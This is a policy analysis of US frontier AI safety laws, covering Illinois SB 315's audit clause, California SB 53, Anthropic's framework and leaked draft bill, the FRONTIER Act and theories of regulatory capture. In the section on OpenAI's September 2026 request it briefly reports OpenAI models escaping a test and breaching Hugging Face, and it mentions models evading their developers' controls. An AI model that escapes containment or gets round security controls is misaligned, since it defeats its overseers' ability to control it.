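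Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report itself, but the developer may still withhold trade secrets and other protected information.

A company that fails to have an audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. A critical report carries no penalty in itself, but an audit could reveal that the company broke its own safety framework, which is a separate violation.

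Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier comparisons, promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons but skips the test on one of them. California's Attorney General might never learn of it without a whistleblower. In Illinois, an auditor who asked for the test records would find the gap and have to report it as a material deviation. If Larkfield had promised only that it "may" run such tests, the auditor would have no deviation to report. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that several developers' frameworks contain such vague commitments, which nobody can meaningfully audit.

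### Where the audit clause came from

Most of SB 315 comes from California, but the audit clause reached it by a different route. On 3 February 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, a close copy of California's SB 53 with a 15-day deadline for incident reports and no audits. The clause on federal rules in the Illinois General Assembly text still refers to incident reporting "to the State of California", which is much more reliable evidence of the text's source than matching definitions are.

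In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, required yearly audits. Auditors had to identify any part of a developer's safety plan that was too unclear for them to judge compliance, as in California's deleted clause. The bill also barred developers from deploying a model that would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, much like the ban Hochul had removed from New York's bill. SB 315 kept the audits but not the ban.

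In 2024, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* analysis had already proposed requiring third-party audits from 2028 in the bill, which Newsom later vetoed. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal did not ask for audits, and its federal framework came out in June 2026, after Illinois had passed SB 315, so neither was the source of the Illinois audit requirement.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that Senator Don Harmon filed SB 315 in January 2025. The bill cleared a committee that March but stalled from April 2025 until May 2026. On 11 May 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment replacing its whole text with AI provisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) largely followed SB 3312 but added audits and shortened the incident deadline to 72 hours.

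A Senate committee approved the amendment 13 to 0 two days later. The full Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, after further amendments, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May without changing it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

### How the clause changed in May

The table compares four versions of the audit duty.

| | California's SB 53, July 2025 | HB 4705 | SB 315, 11 May 2026 | SB 315 as enacted |
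|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of audits | 2030 | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| What the auditor reports | Whether the developer substantially followed its protocol; where the protocol was too vague to judge | Any breach of the plan; where the plan was too vague to judge; unreasonable redactions and possible false statements | Any breach of section 10 | Whether the developer substantially complied; material deviations |
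| What the state receives or can see | A summary | The unredacted report | The report, redacted only where federal law requires | The report without trade secrets and other protected information |

Most of the changes to SB 315 came in the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on 19 May. It set stricter rules on who could be an auditor. At the 13 May hearing, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as one.

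Other changes gave developers an extra year to prepare, the power to restrict what auditors wrote down and took away, and the right to keep trade secrets from the state. Auditors no longer had to list every instance of noncompliance, only material deviations.

The amendment also changed the clause on federal rules. The earlier text let developers follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's. The new version lets them use a federal rule to comply with the whole act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. If a federal standard didn't require audits, companies would still have to meet the Illinois audit requirement unless Congress overrode state law.

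A report by the non-profit Capitol News Illinois, carried by the newspaper group CNHI, lists four sources of recommendations and requests for the amendments: the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, the advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53 as Secure AI Project. This is better evidence of a company's involvement than exists for California's late changes, though it comes from a news report and not an official paper. The report also does not link the sources to particular clauses. Curran's complaint probably explains the auditor qualifications. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the confidentiality rules, but the agency might equally have asked for the extra year, since it had to set up the reporting system.

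The 19 May text exempted the original developer of a model when an unaffiliated company modified it. Trade associations had asked for this exemption in California without success. The version the Senate passed on 21 May lacks the exemption, so Edly-Allen must have removed it in one of the two further amendments she filed on 20 and 21 May.

### The rival bill that OpenAI supported

A month before AI text was added to SB 315, OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting different bills. OpenAI supported SB 3444, Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under this bill, a developer would not have been liable for a catastrophe, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a report with each model. It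 would have had to explain "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, without having to hire any.

Under SB 3444, a developer with a similar safety protocol could have qualified for the protection by agreeing to the EU's rules under Article 56, which covers codes of practice, or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. In August 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had asked Newsom to accept the same two alternatives. The pairing is unusual enough to suggest that the bill's drafters used OpenAI's ideas, though no official document confirms it.

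*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported on 17 April that Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, a Senate bill with the same title as Didech's bill. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the liability limit a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Hoodline (2026) lists third-party audits among SB 3261's requirements. Anthropic was therefore supporting an Illinois bill with compulsory audits at least three weeks before SB 315 contained any.

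An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by PPC Land, said the company supported approaches like SB 3444 because they focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in exchange for a very weak requirement. SB 315 does not include the liability protection OpenAI requested, and its section 30 preserves existing legal rights and remedies.

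### What companies wanted, and when

| Date in 2026 | Position | Progress of SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| By 17 April | OpenAI supports SB 3444; Anthropic supports SB 3261 | No AI text yet |
| Before the vote on 21 May | OpenAI and Anthropic testify in favour of SB 315; the American Innovators Network objects to the audits | Before the Senate, with audits included |
| 20 May | TechNet objects to the audits | Senate committee approves the second amendment 13–0 |
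| 27 May | Chamber of Progress opposes the bill; Anthropic praises it | House passes it 110–0 |
| 15 July | OpenAI lists audits among the core elements of a state law | Nine days after signature |

Illinois enacted the audit requirement over the objections of trade associations. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee that the state would be making private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill and called the audits premature, according to the NYU Stern Center.

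Google's and Meta's positions are harder to establish. Capitol News Illinois quoted neither company in its reports on the two votes. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* identifies Google as a partner of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that wrote a letter opposing the bill on the day of the House vote. Google may have agreed with the letter, but its partnership with the group does not prove that.

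The audit duty is closer to something Anthropic asked for and got. Anthropic supported a bill with audits in April, then testified for SB 315 in May and asked for changes to the bill. On the day the House voted, Fernandez said that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. But Anthropic could support a bill without having requested every clause, and in April it also had a reason to promote an alternative to OpenAI's bill. The evidence shows that Anthropic willingly accepted audits and probably helped to edit the clause, but not that it put the idea into the bill.

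OpenAI accepted the audit requirement later. In mid-April it supported a bill without audits, and by 21 May it had testified for one that included them. Capitol News Illinois reports that both companies supported SB 315 "throughout its process", which means from about 13 May, when legislators announced it. By then Edly-Allen had written the audits into the text.

It is less clear that OpenAI gave way because the bill was bound to pass. The committee's unanimous vote on 13 May was a strong sign that it would, but other signs came later. Emanuel Welch, the Speaker of the House, became the bill's chief House sponsor on 21 May, and on the evening of 27 May Pritzker posted that he looked forward to signing it. OpenAI had another reason to support SB 315, because the bill served its strategy of getting large states to pass matching laws. It may have accepted the audit clause to get such a law in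 a third state.

In July, Lehane wrote that legislation often includes "additional provisions to secure the votes needed for passage", but he named audits as one of three core elements that other states should copy. He warned that adding much more would create a patchwork. The audits were already law by then, so his statement is good evidence of OpenAI's policy in July but weak evidence of what the company wanted in April.

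A letter dated before 11 May in which OpenAI or Anthropic asked for audits would change this assessment. Illinois also collects witness slips, forms on which people and organisations register support for or opposition to a bill. These could date a company's position more exactly, but they would rarely show what wording it had asked for.

### Whether anyone can do the audits

The trade associations objected mainly that there were no certified auditors of frontier AI safety, no settled auditing methods and no agreed safety standards to audit against.

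The act's wording partly supports this objection. In finance, "generally accepted auditing standards" are written rules that professional organisations maintain. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and Illinois did not appoint anyone to write one. In 2025, California's legislators took the shortage of auditors seriously enough to propose starting audits in 2030, two years later than Illinois. The EU code excuses a company that searches properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator, but Illinois has no such exception. A developer there that could not find an auditor would depend on the Attorney General or a court to treat the violation as minor.

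Didech replied that House legal staff and a working group of legislators had looked for suitable firms and found a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms that could do the work. Supporters also argue that requiring audits creates a market for them, because firms have little reason to train AI auditors until every large developer must buy an audit each year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise.

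The audit is also narrower than the objection implies. The NYU Stern Center calls it "relatively modest" because it checks whether developers follow their own frameworks, not whether the safeguards are good enough. An auditor can compare a developer's promises with records of what its staff did without determining how dangerous a model is. The law firm Akerman describes combining disclosure with audits as a familiar way to regulate that relies on private expertise the state may lack.

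These replies are more convincing about the number of auditors than about their quality. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and only a handful of companies are likely to need one. An audit firm could depend on one or two clients for most of its income without having a financial interest in them under the act's definition. Publishing the auditor's methods and conflicts lets outsiders spot a lenient audit, but redactions may hide the details they need.

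The subjective judgments Linero points to are partly a result of the May amendments. The 11 May text required an auditor to report any breach, but under the final text the auditor must decide whether a breach was material and whether the company complied "substantially". The more flexible standard protects developers from criticism over trivial mistakes, but it makes two auditors more likely to disagree.

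Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that start-ups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. But only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit, and they are not in that position. Kudon answered that $500 million would come to seem a small sum as the industry grew. He may be right, since the act does not adjust the threshold for growth or inflation, but that is a reason to revise the threshold later.

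### Why Illinois is an imperfect comparison with California

Illinois acted after two other states had done most of the drafting. California's definitions and framework rules were already in force, so Illinois legislators could focus on a single addition. California's legislators had negotiated the whole law at once, under a governor who had vetoed its predecessor.

The public debate had also changed. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, testified in May 2026 that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had said its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public.

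Federal politics may have helped the bill too. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois legislated despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. At the signing, Pritzker said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Springfield Business Journal), so a stricter law suited his political message.

The cost to the state could explain part of the difference. Reviewing audit summaries would have added to California's expenses, whereas Illinois charges large developers for the cost of administering its act.

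The bill had different legislative sponsors in California and Illinois, but Secure AI promoted it in both states. Because the audits were removed in California and enacted in Illinois, the quality of Secure AI's campaign alone is unlikely to have decided the result.

The largest gap in the evidence is what companies said about audits in California. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on record as asking legislators there to keep or delete the clause. If either company privately opposed it in August 2025, that company's support in Illinois was a change of policy. If neither did, someone else persuaded California's legislators to remove the clause, and the two companies' later support does little to explain why the states differ.

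## Proposals to Congress in 2026: company drafts that borrow from state law

Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement about two weeks before Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the federal government and took several of its central definitions from California's SB 53. It used California's figures again in a draft bill that it gave to congressional offices. The draft leaked in October. Statutes therefore also influence companies' proposals, and a future federal law could resemble a company's proposal because both copied California.

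### What Anthropic took from California

In the framework, Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk "in line with the definition provided in California SB 53". Such documented attribution is rare in the state records. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal had referred only to "significant harm" and did not cover incident reporting. California's legislators supplied the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage, along with the list of reportable incidents, and Anthropic adopted both with some changes.

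In 2025 Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of $100 million, but its 2026 framework uses the $500 million threshold from California's SB 53. Someone who compared only the framework and the law might credit Anthropic with a number that legislators had chosen over its own.

| Subject | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
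| Size of developer | Over $500 million in revenue, for the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Risks given priority | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by models; evasion of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that could worsen the other three |
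| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days |
| Certificate of compliance | None | Yearly, to a federal agency |
| Contractors who report dangers | No new protection | Protected from retaliation |
| Outside evaluation | Developers describe any they use | Compulsory |
| Power to block a model | None | Several options |

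Some of these changes would make the rules stricter. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's and matches the one in the EU's AI Act. The rule on stolen weights resembles one that New York's legislature passed in 2025 before Hochul had it removed. Anthropic has also changed its position on contractors. In 2024 it asked California to limit whistleblower rules to direct employees.

Anthropic's framework narrows the revenue test by counting only revenue from AI. A carmaker with $100 billion in sales and no AI income would count as a large developer under California's law if it trained one frontier model. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have the main duties only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

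The main additions are outside evaluation and a power to block models. Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator with access to unredacted reports and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's risk assessment. An Illinois auditor checks only whether a developer obeys the law and keeps its own promises.

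Anthropic offered several options for blocking models and wrote that there was much room for debate. An agency might act if a developer had not published its reports, if an evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more direct, writing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

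### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in the House of Representatives also borrows from California. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, Bullock (2026) found some of the June draft's transparency provisions "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53.

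The June draft also went beyond the state laws. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license outside auditors, write rules on their conflicts of interest and revoke licences. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety frameworks and model cards. Bullock thought this power was the draft's main advantage, because a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that covers each required topic with little substance. He was less impressed by the draft's enforcement, because it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate.

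Obernolte and Trahan accepted one request that developers had made for years, a federal law that overrides state ones. Under their draft, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Anthropic's framework had asked for something narrower. It argued that Congress should leave state law alone unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposed, and even then should override state rules only on matters that the federal law expressly took over. Bullock would have accepted replacing the three state safety laws with the federal regime, but he expected courts to read the draft as overriding more than those three laws.

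The June draft and Anthropic's framework both call for published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside evaluation. The two documents appeared about a week apart and both drew on SB 53, so these similarities are weak evidence that either influenced the other.

### How Anthropic's draft bill would work

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it the same day.

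Much of the draft would turn California's duties into federal ones. The Chinese journalist 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, lists a safety framework, transparency reports, protection for internal whistleblowers and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. The procedure for blocking a model is new:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Developers may pay them, but the fee cannot depend on the result, as in Illinois.
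2. An evaluator periodically assesses a developer and its frontier models.
3. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
4. If the department wants to stop the model, it must ask a federal court in Washington, DC, and make its own detailed case.
5. The judge decides whether the risk meets the bill's test and whether to issue an order.

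To meet the test, a risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Suppose that on a Monday an evaluator finishes testing a model from Larkfield, the invented developer, and finds that it would give amateurs real help in making a dangerous virus. The evaluator would have until Thursday to tell the Commerce Department. In court, Larkfield could argue that an attack was not imminent because nobody was known to be planning one. The department could reply that the danger would begin as soon as the public could use the model. The outcome might depend more on how the judge interpreted "imminent" than on the number of likely victims.

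Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had taken the thresholds "directly from existing standards in California law". That is true of the numbers, but they have a different purpose in SB 53, where they help determine which risks developers must describe and manage. Such a risk must be "foreseeable and material" but need not be imminent. SB 53 gives no one the power to block a model, so California's legislators never decided how much harm should be likely before a government could block one.

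陈 points out that no publicly known AI incident would have met the draft's test. The power could still be useful, because the test concerns harm that a model might cause in the future. But a court would usually have to act on predictions, which a developer can dispute more easily than evidence of past harm.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but child safety laws would remain, according to Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The federal draft would instead give them 15 days, the period Anthropic requested from California in 2024.

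### Where the draft departs from the published framework

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The overall design comes from the framework, but the draft is weaker on several points.

| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government might license them, rate them and assign them at random | Register and certify themselves |
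| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, a poor evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds |
| Role of the courts | Prior court approval is one option | Court approval always needed |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which developers are covered; possible role for agency rules | Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
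| State laws | Override only if federal rules match the framework's strongest measures | Overrides the three state safety laws |

The treatment of imminent danger changed most between the framework and the draft. In the framework, Anthropic suggested that an agency might impose temporary limits when danger was imminent, before a judge had ruled, and that these would lapse if a court did not uphold them. Under the draft, a model could be blocked only if the danger was imminent.

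In June, Anthropic had also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the evaluator who asks the least of them, and had suggested random assignment as one remedy. The draft leaves out random assignment and licensing, and Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

These choices are the most useful thing the leak revealed, because a published framework can list several options without choosing, but a bill has to specify who decides and by what standard. Anthropic chose the options on evaluators and blocking that gave the government less power over developers. The company may still have wanted more than the draft contains, because its staff may have written what they thought Congress would pass. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law.

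The leak also revealed that Anthropic had shared its draft privately with Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino as saying that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that Anthropic therefore gave the text to a few congressional offices already working on the subject. If the draft had not leaked and a member of Congress had later introduced some of its clauses, the public would have had no way to trace them to the company.

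On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that, in his account, staff went further than the task required and wrote the override of state laws too broadly. The draft may therefore be poor evidence of what he wanted, but it is much better evidence of what Anthropic asked Congress for, since congressional staff would have worked from the text they received.

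According to the same report, Amodei described working on a substitute for California's SB 1047 and talking to governors. If the substitute was SB 53, Anthropic helped shape that law in ways the official papers do not record. But the report only briefly paraphrases Amodei, who has a stake in the matter, and it does not identify any clause that he or Anthropic proposed.

### Whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop

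Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it had no standards or licences for evaluators and gave the Commerce Department little power to change the rules. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

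He also objected to the instructions for the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge who had already found an imminent risk of mass death would be unlikely to ignore that harm, but listing only the harms of an order could still matter in a close case.

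Calvin's most serious claim is that the draft would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Its effect on federal powers is less clear. According to 陈, other federal bodies could no longer halt a frontier model on their own. Cimino said the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls.

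Only months earlier, on 12 June, the Trump administration had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from public use. If Cimino is right, the federal government would keep that power, and Calvin's criticism would apply mainly to the states.

The June order also helps explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". Bullock, who wants stronger federal regulation, also criticised the order for giving the company no due process. But a bill could guarantee a hearing without requiring judges to give no weight to experts' findings.

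Cimino compared the proposed court procedure to emergency action against dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that a court can issue a temporary order against a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer. He wanted courts to be able to do the same with AI models and hear the arguments afterwards, because some mistakes could be irreversible. His proposal resembles the option of temporary limits in Anthropic's framework.

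Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. Cimino's clearest commitment was on state law. He said a new version would make it more explicit that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not constrain regulation at either the state or federal level. He agreed that the standard for blocking must not be so high that the government could never use the power, but he did not promise a particular change.

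### OpenAI's request of September 2026

OpenAI published its own request on 9 September, in a post by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, it asked Congress to require:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity;
- clear rules for reporting incidents;
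- monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developer intends;
- prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls;
- "alignment-evaluation gates" before a model's release.

The first three items overlap with Anthropic's framework, and state laws already cover parts of them. The gates differ more from Anthropic's draft. The word "gates" implies that a developer could not release a model until it had passed certain tests, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to persuade a judge to stop the release.

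The written-notice rule would go further than SB 53, which requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A developer might not have to report a model that broke out of a test and harmed nobody, unless the model had also deceived the developer. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed such an escape, in which its models breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The request may have been a response to that escape, though Lehane's list does not establish this.

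OpenAI's position had changed since August 2025, when Lehane asked California to let developers follow the EU code or a federal testing agreement instead of state rules. Under his strategy of "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the standard that state laws had already set. If OpenAI helped shape the laws in California and New York, as Lehane claims, some of what he wants Congress to copy may have come from OpenAI.

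In the same post, OpenAI also supported four California bills on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and protections for children who use chatbots. Newsom had signed two of them the day before, so the post cannot have influenced those decisions. OpenAI may have lobbied for them earlier, but its support does not show that it wrote any of their provisions.

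### Why pending bills are weaker evidence

A match between a company's proposal and a pending bill shows only that the bill's sponsors were willing to put the idea forward. Two House members can release a draft without any votes, but a provision must get past committees, opponents and the president to become law. Bullock noted that neither Obernolte nor Trahan appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

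Two of the provisions that SB 53 shared with Anthropic's proposal, the $100 million revenue figure and the 30 days for correcting a breach, were in the text of 17 July 2025 but are not in the enacted law.

Common sources also make borrowing harder to trace at the federal level than in the states. A bill introduced in 2027 might use the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion because its drafters had read SB 53, one of the laws that copied it, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. Researchers could not tell which from the numbers alone. More distinctive provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for evaluators or the instruction to decide "without deference", would be better evidence. Because the leaked draft has a known author and was public by October 2026, researchers can check later bills for those provisions.

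### What was law by early December 2026

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still offered an "early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

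Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Whether federal law should override state laws will probably remain a central dispute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal law must replace state rules to be worthwhile (Londono, 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*).

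Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is not legislation, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

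Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his 12 September proposal for evaluators inside companies. The accord came 17 days after his essay, so the essay could have influenced it, but officials and companies may already have been discussing the idea. The accord could change what companies do sooner than any of the bills, since its first deadline is 31 December. But companies have only promised the White House that they will meet that deadline, and no federal AI safety statute would let the government fine a company for missing it.

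## Regulatory capture or use of industry expertise

AI companies had published or practised many of the ideas in the new laws before legislators enacted them. That alone is not regulatory capture, since a company can propose a rule that serves the public. Social scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how to distinguish capture from the use of industry expertise, and their main theories lead to different expectations about AI law.

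### Three theories of industry influence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought established firms usually prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such rules because each loses too little to make resistance worthwhile, while the industry gains enough to pay for political support.

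Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened railways less because the average rail journey was longer. The pattern fits his theory, but it shows only that the rules matched certain interests. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on it. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses.

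Under the theory of regulatory capture, the leading AI developers would want licensing or other barriers to new rivals. OpenAI and Microsoft favoured licensing in 2023, but none of the new laws includes it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars too often infer capture from the fact that a rule benefits someone, which nearly every rule does. They reserve the word for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

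- describe the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry deliberately sought this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

A motive does not meet the third requirement. They write that if a son quarrels with his father days before someone murders the father, investigators may suspect the son, but the quarrel alone is not enough to convict him. The standard is very demanding. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board is the American case that comes closest to meeting it, but even there they consider the proof of the industry's action elusive.

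Carpenter and Moss also separate degrees of capture. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new regime. Under *weak capture*, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains from it. They add *corrosive capture*, in which companies make rules less strict or less costly than the public interest requires. For AI law, this suggests that developers that cannot stop a law will try to soften it, which is nearly the opposite of what Stigler's theory suggests. Carpenter and Moss think weakened rules are less likely to count as capture when elected legislators weaken them than when a regulator does, because voters can hold legislators to account.

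Lobbyists spend most of their time on politicians who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free labour for legislators, who care about more issues than their staff can handle. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue supplies research, draft text and political intelligence, which lets legislators do more of what they already wanted to do.

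The effect of a lobbyist's help depends on its form. Suppose an office spends 10 of its 40 weekly staff hours on AI, and a lobbyist's finished memo saves it eight hours. If its priorities stay the same, it will put two of those hours into AI and six into other work. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a simple grant. They think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, in which the lobbyist contributes, for example, an hour of drafting for every hour the office spends on AI. Each hour the office spends on AI then achieves twice as much, so the office may take time away from housing or schools.

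This theory fits parts of the AI record well. Anthropic gave its federal draft bill to congressional offices that were already working on the subject. Senator Scott Wiener had outlined a frontier AI law in 2023, so Anthropic and the advocacy groups did not need to persuade him in 2025, but they could help him. Hall and Deardorff also expected public-interest groups without campaign money to get access to like-minded legislators, as the three groups that sponsored SB 53 did. The theory fits the trade associations less well, because they took their requests to a committee that was advancing a bill they opposed. Their position of "oppose unless amended" was closer to an offer to trade than an offer to help.

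On this account, a company can gain influence without anyone behaving improperly. Legislators act on sincere beliefs, but groups that can afford lobbyists get more of their causes advanced. Hall and Miler apply the same model to legislators who challenge government agencies' decisions. This may happen to New York's new AI office once it starts making rules, if developers that dislike a rule give sympathetic legislators material to contest it.

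### What interviews and public records add

The most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy came out before any of the three state laws. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or groups from American civil society, three from EU organisations and one from a British think tank. The lead author showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked them to add any that were missing and say which mattered most in AI policy.

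| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Voluntary safety policies that become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money for university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
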